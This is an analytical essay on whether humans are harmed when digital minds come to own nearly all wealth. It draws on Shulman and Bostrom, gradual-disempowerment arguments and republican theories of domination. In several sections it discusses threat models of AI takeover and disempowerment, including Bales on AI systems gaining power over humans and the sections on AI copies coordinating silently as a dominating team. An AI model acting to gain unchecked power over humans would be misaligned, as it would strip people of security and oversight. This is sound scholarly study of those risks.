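# Whether a shrinking human share of resources harms humans by costing them power and security

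## How humans can grow richer while owning less of the world

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests may matter morally. Whether any existing AI system is one is an open question. If digital minds become numerous, they could make the economy grow enormously, since anyone with the hardware can copy them like other software. They might also come to own most of what they produce. Humans could then be far richer than people are today while the human share, the fraction of all wealth and natural resources that humans own, fell close to zero.

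One view is that nobody in such a world has reason to complain, because every human has more than before. Another is that people who own almost none of the total keep their property only as long as the owners of the rest let them, and that this dependence is a loss even if those owners never take any of it.

### Three ways of dividing the world

Much of the discussion starts from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), in which the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human can. They describe nine routes to this. Digital minds may need much less energy than humans to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might give a digital mind thousands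 of years of experience in one calendar year. Designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. Digital minds could also multiply as fast as people can buy hardware for them, so even minds with an ordinary capacity for happiness might together experience far more of it than humanity does. Some of these routes work only under particular theories of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom think that most popular theories allow at least one.

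The simplest utilitarian view is that everyone should maximise total well-being. If there are super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, this view implies that humans should hand over everything to them and die out once humans are no longer useful. Less demanding principles can also harm humans. If a state pays every citizen the same basic income and digital citizens multiply quickly, the payment has to fall below what a human needs to survive.

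Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that C may be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view. They therefore want to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. C also hedges against the chance that one's moral theory is wrong, and it gives both sides less reason to fight for everything.

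Whether humans grow richer as their share shrinks depends on how much the economy grows. If the economy became a million times larger than today's, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's total. Divided evenly among a population of the present size, that would give everyone a hundred times today's average. But if the economy became only a thousand times larger, the same 0.01% would be a tenth of today's total, and humans would be much poorer than they are now.

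It also depends on how quickly humans run out of good uses for wealth. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, a hundredfold increase brings only a third of the gain from a millionfold increase. The economy would then have to grow by a factor of about 10<sup>40</sup> for a 0.01% share to give humans 90% of the gain they would get from owning all of it. If the value of an extra unit instead falls with the square of wealth, a hundredfold increase already brings 99% of the possible gain. Shulman and Bostrom do not commit to either curve. Their 90% is plausible if human needs level off fairly sharply, but much less plausible if people would keep finding worthwhile uses for whole galaxies.

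### A shrinking share without any losses

The human share of wealth can fall as far as it does under Policy C without any settlement or transfer. Suppose humans own 99 of the world's 100 units of wealth and AI systems own one, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI-owned wealth grows by 15%.

| Years from the start | Human wealth, as a multiple of its starting level | Human share of all wealth |
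|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 91% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 51% |
| 75 | 39 | 10% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 1.1% |

After a century humans have about 131 times as much wealth as they began with and own roughly 1% of the world. After about 152 years their share falls to the 0.01% of policy C, and they are more than 1,600 times richer than at the start. Human wealth rises in every year of the example. The human share after *t* years is 1 / (1 + (1/99)(1.15/1.05)<sup>*t*</sup>), and it falls towards zero as long as AI-owned wealth keeps growing faster than human wealth. The smaller the gap between the growth rates, the longer this takes. If AI-owned wealth grew by 6% a year instead of 15%, humans would still own half of everything after 480 years.

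Such a gap could last for several reasons, according to Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay about what happens to human owners if the transition stays peaceful. In periods of rapid change, most growth comes from new firms and new kinds of asset, and existing owners cannot buy into all of them. Owners also know less about a new business than the agents who run it, so they cannot charge those agents the full value of the capital they provide, and the agents reinvest the difference. Even a loss of 1% in each "economic generation" compounds, leaving the original owners with half of their initial share after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that today's incumbents capture less than half of new value. At exactly half, seven rounds would leave them with under 1% of their initial share. He nonetheless predicts lives of great abundance for almost all humans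 while this happens.

One reader's reply to Millidge points out that the argument assumes human owners have an information disadvantage. If people learn to build AI agents that serve their owners faithfully and compete as well as any others, that disadvantage disappears and humans probably keep most of the capital. The leak of capital to AI systems also requires that they can keep what they earn, legally or in practice. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) treats legal recognition of owners that no human controls as an eventual possibility. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more direct route through "A-corps", corporations run by AI systems, and acknowledges that successful ones would accumulate resources. The growth example therefore describes a possible path, but its likelihood depends a good deal on legal and design choices that nobody has yet made.

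### Ownership, wages and headcount

The human share of wealth is different from labour's share of income, which is already falling. Workers' share of income in the United States was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that this is the lowest figure since government records began in 1947. Roytburg also reports that the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains behind the fall mainly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, with AI adding little so far. The money that workers did not receive went largely to other people, who own shares and firms, so the human share of wealth did not move.

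In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that labour and capital currently complement each other. A third hammer adds little for somebody with two hands, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. Once machines can do all the work, robots stay useful however many there are, and the share of income going to capital owners rises to 100%. People still own the capital in this projection, but rather few of them do. American incomes before redistribution now have a Gini coefficient of 0.42 and wealth has one of 0.75, where 0 means equality and 1 means that one person has everything. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to rise past the current wealth figure because the assets that gain most, company shares and private start-ups, are the most concentrated. In the long run, they expect nearly everything to go to those who start out richest, save the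 most and invest for long-run growth. *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, objects that they simply assume humans will go on owning the capital and AI systems will acquire no substantial property of their own.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models the after-tax capital income that reaches a country's population as (1 − τ)(1 − ζ)*rK*, where *K* is the stock of capital, *r* its return, τ the tax rate and ζ the fraction that outsiders own. The paper notes that it makes no difference to the domestic population whether those outsiders are foreign nationals or autonomous AI systems. If wages and ζ are both zero, humans own everything and earn nothing from work, as in Trammell and Patel's scenario. If wages are zero and ζ is close to 1, humans live on a small share of capital income and whatever they can tax. Sharing out human-owned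 capital more evenly would reduce inequality among humans without changing ζ.

Humans' share of the population is also separate from their share of wealth. A few billion humans could own all the hardware on which a trillion digital minds run. Humans would then be a tiny part of the population but hold all the wealth. A digital majority can therefore mean that digital minds exceed humans in number, in wealth, or in both. A large but poor digital majority might still matter if its members can vote, because voters control property law.

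### Why economies and states have served people

The growth example seems to leave human purchasing power intact, but a falling share could still matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it, since the institutions that now serve people do so partly because they need them.

People steer those institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because the institutions need them. Firms make coffee for people because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because firms need their work. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper argues that this need pushed governments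 towards wider political rights and public schooling. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, need most of their people less. They tax them little, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less answerable to everyone else. A state that drew its revenue from AI systems, and used them as its police and civil servants, would need its people far less than a rentier state does.

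Paying people an income out of AI profits would solve poverty but might worsen their loss of power and security. Citizens who once supported the state would depend on it instead, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens.

Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, humans keep substantial and perhaps growing wealth but lose economic and political influence as AI systems control more resources and make more decisions. A booming economy may hide this loss. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Humans who grow richer while their share of wealth shrinks are disempowered in the relative sense, but this might lead to the absolute kind. If land is fixed in supply and everyone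 bids in proportion to wealth, humans who own 1% of all wealth end up with about 1% of the land, however many times richer they have become in other goods. The same applies to anything else that growth cannot increase.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the usefulness of labour. They expect redistribution to become easier once people no longer need to be rewarded for effort, and they think ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to do damage. A comment beneath *Capital in the 22nd Century* replies that biological weapons, their main example, threaten humans much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. *How to Count AIs* defends A-corps on the grounds that humans will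 still vote and regulate, but this assumes the disputed point that votes keep their force when the state no longer needs the voters. The rentier states, the closest thing to evidence in *Gradual Disempowerment*, support a tendency but do not show that a rich state stops looking after people it has no use for.

### Keeping the bargain

Shulman and Bostrom did not regard policy C as a finished solution. They write that describing a future in which both sides do well is easier than finding an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other ex post", that is, after the bargain has taken effect. Both sides may gain from agreeing to the bargain, but a much stronger digital population could later take the last 0.01% as well, and there are serious doubts about whether property rights would stop it.

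They suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well, want to preserve the arrangement and build the same wish into their successors. They ask whether it is acceptable to engineer minds so that they will consent, and cautiously lean towards yes, partly because programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They compare the protected humans to other minorities that societies support at some expense, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison may not reassure everyone, since the humans, like the rhinos, would depend on their protectors' goodwill to survive.

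The arrangement would also have to be very durable. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep their historical frequency but happen on digital timescales, a human would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or full compensation. Suppose a society runs a thousand times faster than humans do and has one upheaval per century of its own experienced time. A human would then live through one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. An owner with a 99% chance of keeping their property through each upheaval would have about a 0.03% chance of keeping it through all 800.

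The same paper contains larger claims on behalf of humans than policy C does. Bostrom and Shulman put forward three minimum levels, very tentatively, and say that the case for each is weaker than for the one before:

- everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life;
- everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe;
- existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, with broad distribution.

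If eight billion people each received a quadrillionth of all resources, together they would have 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of what policy C allots. The 10% figure is a thousand times that allotment. Bostrom and Shulman do not derive it from anything, and it is hard to defend by consumption alone if a fantastically good life takes so much less. A wish for security or influence would be a more natural reason to want 10%.

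### Three claims about harm

The case that a small share of resources harms humans rests on three distinct claims. The first is that a small share makes later loss more likely, because people who own little of the total have less to bargain with and less to defend themselves with. The second is that insecurity is bad in itself, because someone whose wealth depends on the restraint of others is worse off now, beyond any expected loss, even if the loss never comes. The third concerns domination, which means being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not that agent uses it. Power is unchecked when no law, norm or counter-power stops its holder from using it at will. Republican political philosophers hold that living under such power is a loss of freedom, however unlikely its use.

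Ordinary welfare accounting can handle the claim about later loss. It estimates how well people's lives go in each possible future, weights each future by its probability and adds up the results, so a greater chance of expropriation lowers the total. It doesn't capture the other two claims, that being exposed to loss and lacking power are harms in themselves. Imagine two worlds in which humans are a hundred times richer than today and live identical lives. In one, humans can block any change to the laws that protect their property. In the other, a digital majority could change those laws tomorrow but never does. Welfare accounting would include any fear this caused, but people in the second world may feel none. The two worlds then come out equal, and anyone who thinks the second is worse has to count the exposure or the lack of power as a harm in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*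 (2026) uses a separate scale for human influence over civilisation, from 0 to 1, partly because humans might stay numerous and prosperous while their influence fell.

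## The republican argument that dependence is a loss of freedom

The claim about domination comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy named after the Roman republic. Roman writers used *dominatio* for the relation between a slave and a *dominus*, or master. To them, a free person did not depend on a master's will, so a slave whose master never gave an order was still a slave. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, extends the idea to employees, spouses and citizens, and other philosophers have extended it to humans living alongside powerful AI. If these philosophers are right, humans who own very little of the world could be less free than people are today, even if they live well.

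### What counts as domination

Pettit starts from single choices, each a set of options open to somebody, such as speaking for the government, speaking against it or staying silent. Another agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates the choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will. If an employer could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets the worker say anything, the worker speaks with the employer's permission. Pettit counts this as latitude rather than liberty.

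Pettit reserves the serious complaint for unchecked power over the basic liberties, since much unchecked power is trivial. The basic liberties are choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society and that everyone can exercise at the same time. In a modern society they might include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house, getting access to material resources and making contracts. Free citizens have adequate and equal security in these choices. Their security is adequate if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other's power to interfere.

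This is the eyeball test, and it concerns people's reasons for fear or deference more than their feelings. A timid person who trembles before someone harmless still passes, while a slave fails even if he fears nobody. Someone who flatters a rich neighbour in the hope of a gift also passes, because the flattery comes from a wish for patronage and not from the neighbour's power to interfere.

The standard example is the kindly master. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Even if Torvald means well and regrets having this power, Nora can act as she likes only because he lets her, and republicans want the law to take the power away. Nora can be unfree without knowing about Torvald's power, but in Pettit's view Torvald must know about it, because an agent can't use its means at will if it is unaware of them.

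Critics reply that this makes domination far too common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) mentions Kramer's "gentle giants", people strong enough to overpower their neighbours who never would. It also cites Friedman, who proposes that only actual or attempted interference should count, though a woman who escapes abuse by constantly placating her husband would then not count as dominated. Republicans usually answer that a giant who would go to prison for assault cannot assault people at will. On this view, domination depends on what someone can do without risking a penalty, and the same test ought to apply to people who are rich instead of strong.

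### Harrington on property and rule

Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), argued that rule follows "the balance of dominion or property in land". If one man owns about three quarters of a country's land, the government is an absolute monarchy. If the nobility and clergy own that much, it is a mixed monarchy, and if ownership is spread so widely that no small group outweighs the rest, it is a commonwealth. A government that does not match the balance can last only a short time, by force. An even split between nobles and people is worse, because one side has to "eat out" the other.

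Harrington gives two reasons why property brings power. The first is that people in need depend on those who can provide for them, because "he who wants bread is his servant that will feed him." The second is that property gives its owners command of armies. Thomas Hobbes had traced political authority to the sword, and Harrington replied that an army is "a beast that has a great belly", so whoever owns the land that feeds it commands it.

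People's need depends on how much they have, but their vulnerability to force depends more on how much they have compared with others. A family with enough food has no need to serve a neighbour to get it, even if the neighbour has a thousand times more. The labour republicans of the nineteenth century relied on need when they argued that workers had to accept a boss because a privileged few owned the land and tools. Pettit also relies on it when he asks the state to support people whose skills a new technology has made useless, partly so that nobody can exploit their plight to push them into contracts that would put them under someone's power. Humans a hundred times richer than people are today would be largely safe from domination through need, unless land or energy became so expensive that they could not afford necessities. If a shrinking share threatens humans whose wealth is growing,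 it does so mainly through force and control of the law.

In the earlier example of AI-owned wealth outgrowing human wealth, the human share falls below a quarter after about 63 years, when humans are about 21 times richer than at the start. By Harrington's rule, humans would have lost control of the government at that point, and the years around the even split, at about year 50, would have been especially dangerous. Even the 10% that Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest for existing humanity would be too little to keep control, since the remaining 90% is well over three quarters.

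Harrington generalised his rule from a handful of states, including Rome, Turkey and England, and he offers "three parts in four" only as an example. He also doubted that wealth in money could support political power, because it has no "root or foothold", though he made an exception for trading places with little land, such as Holland and Genoa. His doubt would hardly apply to AI systems that owned data centres, factories and power stations, because these are about as fixed in place as land.

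A more serious difficulty is that the rule is about concentration. If a trillion digital minds owned 99.99% of everything in small, separate holdings, no small group of them would outweigh everyone else, and this would resemble a commonwealth in which humans were a small group of owners. A single AI system that owned three quarters of everything would threaten other digital minds as much as humans. So would a single human who owned that much, even though the human share would then be large. Harrington's remedy is a permanent "agrarian" law that limits the largest holdings so that a few owners can't overpower everyone else. Such a law need not guarantee any particular group its share. The human share matters in itself only if digital minds would act together against humans, which is a separate question.

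### From a small share to unchecked power

Pettit's definition and Harrington's rule can be combined into an argument about shares:

1. If the human share of wealth is very small, digital minds own nearly everything else.
2. Those who own nearly everything have unchecked power to interfere in the basic liberties of those who own almost nothing.
3. An agent with unchecked power to interfere in people's basic liberties dominates them, whether or not it uses that power.
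4. Domination is a loss of freedom, and losing freedom is a harm.
5. So a very small share harms humans, even if they are richer than before and nobody takes anything from them.

Premise 2 is the weakest, and Pettit does not accept it. He allows that social norms, the wish for esteem or fear of ostracism may be enough to stop richer people from using some of their powers. Later in the same paper he calls law both necessary and sufficient for preventing domination among citizens, which is in slight tension with this. The easiest way to reconcile the two passages is that law has to define the basic liberties and provide most of the protection, while norms can deal with particular threats. Either way, a billionaire with a million times a cleaner's wealth need not dominate the cleaner, and the two can look each other in the eye if the billionaire would face the same courts as anyone else.

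Laws restrain the powerful only while somebody pays for and staffs the courts and police. Pettit compares laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being there, but a body has to keep making antibodies. The law can no longer restrain the wealthy when they can field a stronger force than the state can, change the laws as they please, or supply so much of the state's revenue and staff that it cannot act against them. Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to this last outcome in a state that relies on AI revenue. None of this happens at a fixed percentage of wealth. Humans with 1% of all wealth might be safer in a country where they still run the courts than humans with 30% in a country whose police are machines under somebody else's control.

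The desire for esteem could fail as a check much earlier. Rich people who cheat their poorer neighbours lose friends and customers, and most of them mind. Digital minds might not care what humans think of them. They might care what other digital minds think, and this would protect humans if most digital minds despised theft from humans. But digital minds would then be the stronger group, and nothing outside that group would check its conduct.

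Republicans disagree about how much such a check is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett argued in earlier work that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even when the powerful write them for their own benefit, because nobody can then act on a whim. Pettit wants the people subject to a power to control it. Suppose digital minds wrote a charter of human property rights, gave humans no vote on it and enforced it scrupulously for centuries. The charter would greatly reduce domination by Lovett's earlier standard but not by Pettit's, since the digital minds could repeal it whenever they liked.

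If humans and digital minds share a state, Pettit's "tough-luck test" is more useful. Under this test, citizens who lose a decision should have good reason to think they were merely unlucky, because a fair system in which they had an equal part would have produced the same result without any ill will. Humans could believe this if they sometimes lost a vote on land taxes, but it would be much harder to believe if they lost every vote that affected human property.

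Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, finds a similar gap in arguments that AI systems will disempower humans by gaining power. Power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, while power over others is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses, but no one need lose when someone gains power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become very rich, and the patients gain power too, because they are healthy. Wealth is first of all power to do things, so AI systems could acquire a great deal of it without gaining any power over humans.

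They could still convert one into the other. Bales suggests that AI systems might take resources that humans need, or might seek control over humans to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Both motives for control apply only to systems of middling ability, because weak systems could not control humans and very strong ones would neither need human labour nor fear interference. This offers some hope that strong systems would leave humans alone, but it does not answer republicans, who would consider a digital mind humans' master if it could control them, even if it had no interest in doing so.

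Bales agrees that AI systems could plausibly dominate humans in this sense, even without exercising their power over them, if they become capable and numerous, run crucial military and economic systems, and use those systems to gain wealth, technology and political power. Wealth is only one of these factors, and control of the military looks more important. AI systems might also set up institutions that limit what their own members can do to humans.

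Bales also imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems own the rest of the galaxy. Humans would then have almost no say in the direction of civilisation as a whole, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. They could still live well, and they might be safe if they had weapons that could deter an attack, but even owning all of Earth would not by itself protect them. Harrington treats provinces separately because a foreign power with greater resources at home can rule a province even when its inhabitants own the land there.

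Weapons might keep humans safe without making them free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Schmidt's example of two perfectly matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at any moment. Schmidt argues that they dominate each other. If so, even equal power does not make two sides free unless some rule or institution restrains them both.

So premise 2 is false as a general claim. It becomes plausible when the owners of the larger share can act together and control whatever enforces the law. A falling human share may make that more likely, but humans could also lose control of law enforcement while they still owned most of the wealth, by handing over the police and the army.

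### Sparrow's friendly master and Luck's God

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts with a superintelligent AI that nobody could restrain, so his argument does not need the step from wealth to power. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about AI now try to make sure it will be friendly, which Sparrow thinks misses the point because humans would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

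Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify what it does, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence, although they could argue with it. On this view, they would be unfree even if a friendly AI interfered only for their own good, as a benevolent dictator might, or asked them what they wanted and then did it.

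Sparrow admits that an AI certain never to want to harm us pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he argues that we would still be subject to its will if it could harm us should it want to. We would be free only if it were unable to act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence and is unsure whether a machine with them would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for us.

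Never wanting something is hard to distinguish from being unable to want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit held in 2012 that inner restraints reduce domination only if they "disable", as a deep-seated neurosis does. By that standard, a kind character would not reduce domination, but a hard limit on what a mind can want might. Whether it did would depend on who could remove the limit. An AI that can rewrite its own motives is restrained only by its present wish not to, and if its makers can rewrite them, the makers have the power.

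The republican argument is a problem for the protective digital supermajority that Shulman and Bostrom propose. That majority could make humans much less likely to lose their property. But if its members could change their minds, humans would still depend on their goodwill, which republicans count as a loss of freedom.

Sparrow also thinks humans would fail the eyeball test. Because they could never be a superintelligence's equals, they would have reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to their owners. He uses the test as a guide to whether people feel dominated and assumes such feelings are usually accurate. An AI that is good at putting people at ease might make those feelings unreliable, so Pettit's version, which is about reasons rather than feelings, is safer here. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at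 all, although he allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would count against God. If we should want to be free, and so not to be dominated, then we should hope that there is no God, because God could interfere in anybody's choices and nobody could prevent it. God's goodness would not remove this domination, just as the AI's friendliness did not, and we cannot overthrow God or meet God as an equal. God is also thought to be incapable of immoral desires, but philosophers do not usually deny that God is an agent, so an AI may also be an agent despite limits on what it can want.

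A being incapable of wanting to do wrong arguably has no power to wrong anyone, but it could still act against people's interests when that was right, and Luck thinks we should want it to be able to. He imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day rival them. Their AI stops them if it can act against human interests; otherwise they go ahead. The future in which it stops them is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have alongside someone who would interfere only when it was right. He compares this with parenthood, citing Gheaus's argument that children would lose care and intimacy if their parents had no unchecked power over them.

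Luck's reply leaves most of Sparrow's argument intact. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and make us less free, and denies only that this must be bad overall. For the argument about shares, this makes the loss of freedom a harm that benefits might outweigh. The alien example shows that somebody should be able to stop humans from committing an atrocity, but that power could itself be checked, for example by a court in which the threatened aliens also had a voice. The comparison with parents is limited too, since children grow up, and Luck does not claim that adult humans are like children. His reply works best for a being with nearly perfect judgement, and he is not especially confident that a superintelligence would be one. There is even less reason to expect such judgement from whichever digital minds end up owning most of the world.

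### Kolodny on inferiority, and Pettit's answer

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls the republican concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, one about invasion and one about social hierarchy. His own view, developed in *The Pecking Order* (2023), is that people have a claim against being set beneath another natural person. This can happen because the other person has power over them, has more power over third parties than they do, or receives more regard without deserving it. A hierarchy is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is "tempered", for instance because it is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape.

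Kolodny also objects that republicans treat mere possibilities as harms. Pettit answers by distinguishing an existing agent's ability to interfere with you from the possibility that some agent will one day have that ability. Someone dominates you only in the first case, and this is a fact about the actual world. How much domination matters when interference is very unlikely is a separate question. So while the human share is falling and the checks still hold, humans risk losing their freedom. They lose it when a digital mind, or an organised group of digital minds, can interfere with them at will.

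Pettit also denies that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. Words like "master" and "servitude" refer primarily to power, and inferior rank tends to follow once everybody knows about the power. Slavery and caste are wrong for several reasons, so he thinks they can support both ideals. But he argues that Kolodny's ideal makes a much weaker case for changing the law, because if inferiority were the problem, Torvald's goodwill would be enough to solve it. Nora could also solve it herself by refusing to submit, and would be partly to blame if she did not. This may be unfair to Kolodny, who counts fear of someone's power, or gratitude that they do not use it, as submission. Torvald's goodwill would not solve the problem if Nora were still afraid or grateful.

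It is unclear whether humans can be inferior to a digital mind in Kolodny's sense. Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to one another. He means this to exclude collectives such as companies and states, and a single digital mind with its own point of view is not a collective. But he also traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, and digital minds have no such ancestry. A million copies of a digital mind following one plan might also be more like a company than a person.

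Pettit does not face this difficulty, because he holds that any agent can dominate. An agent is a system that represents its surroundings and can use those representations to achieve goals reliably in varying circumstances. An AI system could meet that definition without being conscious, so it could dominate humans even if it had no interests of its own.

| Case | Pettit | Kolodny, if a digital mind can be a superior |
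|---|---|---|
| A digital mind has unchecked power over humans, who know nothing about it | Domination, if the digital mind knows that it has the power | No inferiority while humans are unaware |
| A kindly digital mind has unchecked power, and humans feel neither fear nor gratitude | Domination | No inferiority, if it neither uses nor welcomes its power |
| A company or state run by digital minds has unchecked power over humans | Domination | No inferiority to the company or state, but perhaps to the individuals who decide for it |
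| Digital minds are far richer, but laws that humans help to control check their power over humans | No domination | Possible inferiority, because they have more power over others or receive more regard |

The last case is the closest to a shrinking human share under good laws. On Pettit's view, humans lose no freedom in it, however small their share becomes. On Kolodny's view, a small share can wrong them even though the laws work, because inferiority depends on how much power they have compared with others. But inferiority also requires a real relationship, so Kolodny would have little to object to if humans kept Earth and hardly ever dealt with the digital minds that owned the rest of the galaxy. On Pettit's view, human freedom would still depend on whether those owners could interfere on Earth whenever they liked.

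## Whether a digital majority can dominate

The members of a digital majority might disagree about almost everything and never act together. The republican argument requires an agent who can interfere with humans at will, and a trillion separate minds may not be such an agent. Philosophers have debated the same problem for human crowds.

### The coalition problem

*Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (Dowding 2011) objects to republicanism on the grounds that some coalition of other people could always stop a person from doing what they want. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, then everyone, even a king, is always dominated, and humans would have no special complaint against digital minds.

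According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Philip Pettit replied in 2011 that a collection of people dominates only if it is a group agent. A group agent, such as a company or a state, has fairly consistent judgements and purposes and a way of getting its members to act on them. The students in a lecture hall could drive the professor out if they all chose to, but on this view they don't dominate the professor unless they have organised themselves to do so.

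Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that republicans can't consistently give this reply. On their view, the state dominates its citizens unless they can control it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. But citizens are not a group agent, because they have no settled way to reconcile their disagreements or to decide who speaks for them. Republicans therefore have to accept that unorganised people can hold a power together that none of them holds alone. Simpson gives the example of holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and could form a human chain. It would be odd to say that they cannot save the swimmer just because they have not yet formed the chain. He calls such a collection of people a team.

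People who can rescue or rebel together can also attack together. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. All three are benevolent and none is planning anything, but the slave would still be wise to avoid displeasing them. Simpson's "Can Do Together" test asks what would happen if every member of a collection of people decided to interfere jointly while everyone else's will stayed the same. If they would succeed, they already have the power to interfere. By this test every person lives under the power of countless collections, so republican freedom is impossible. Simpson proposes dropping the requirement that something external restrain the powerful, so that people can be free while relying on each other's civic virtue.

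Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer with the case of a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her, but even two who wanted to couldn't do it together until each knew what the other wanted, each knew that the other knew, and both could see a way to do it, such as a time and place to meet. Sounding each other out would be dangerous, because most neighbours would be appalled. Lovett and Pettit call people who already meet these conditions of awareness and strategy, and lack only the wish to act, a "capable team". Of the possible teams, only the capable ones dominate. In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, each white customer might know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would help to enforce it, and because they know this, they dominate that customer even if none of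 them gives the order.

This also answers Simpson's point about rebellion. Citizens may be ready to back anyone who protests against an unconstitutional government, but the same norms would lead them to condemn anyone who tried to raise a mob against a neighbour.

Lovett later used the term "latent team" for people who are not organised as a group but are ready to act together when the occasion arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wealthy diners in a restaurant when a homeless man walks in hoping to use the toilet. Lovett's definition includes people who are about to solve their coordination problem, as well as those who have solved it. Lovett and Pettit had earlier been stricter. They admitted that Simpson's three masters might find each other out so easily that the slave has good reason to fear them, but held that he is only at high risk of domination until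 the masters can actually act together.

That is an uncomfortable result, since the slave already has to behave like a slave. The problem would be worse with digital minds. Human conspirators who are nearly able to act usually need days or months to become able, and somebody may notice. Digital minds that exchange messages in milliseconds could become able before any human knew, so Lovett's wider definition fits them better.

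Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan locate domination in a society's laws, norms and customs. Gädeke imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He briefly has unchecked power, but it seems wrong to call him the dominator when the whole society treats him as property. On this view, domination depends on unequal standing, so a woman in a patriarchal society suffers it even if she avoids every man who could become her master. Hasan goes further and denies that individuals as such ever dominate. Pettit and Lovett reply that unjust laws and norms give people the power to dominate, but that people do the dominating.

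### Copies, competitors and markets

These theories imply different conclusions about three kinds of digital majority. In each case, suppose that digital minds own nearly everything and that nobody else could stop them if they acted together.

| Do they dominate humans? | Group agency | Latent team | Can Do Together | Unequal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one mind with the same goals | Yes, if they keep their judgements in line | Yes | Yes | Only if laws or norms rank humans lower |
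| A varied population with competing interests | No | Only where they would back each other against humans | Yes | Only if laws or norms rank humans lower |
| A market in which nobody decides to exclude humans | No | No | Yes, because the traders could combine | Only if the market's rules or customs rank humans lower |

Copies of an AI do not automatically share the same goals. If the original wants forests to spread, its copies will want that too, but if it wants to own a forest itself, they will be its rivals. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI of the first type produces a population of agents with the same goals. Such copies would easily meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions. Each could learn what the others want by consulting its own wishes, and a plan that seemed obvious to one would seem obvious to all, so they might not need to communicate.

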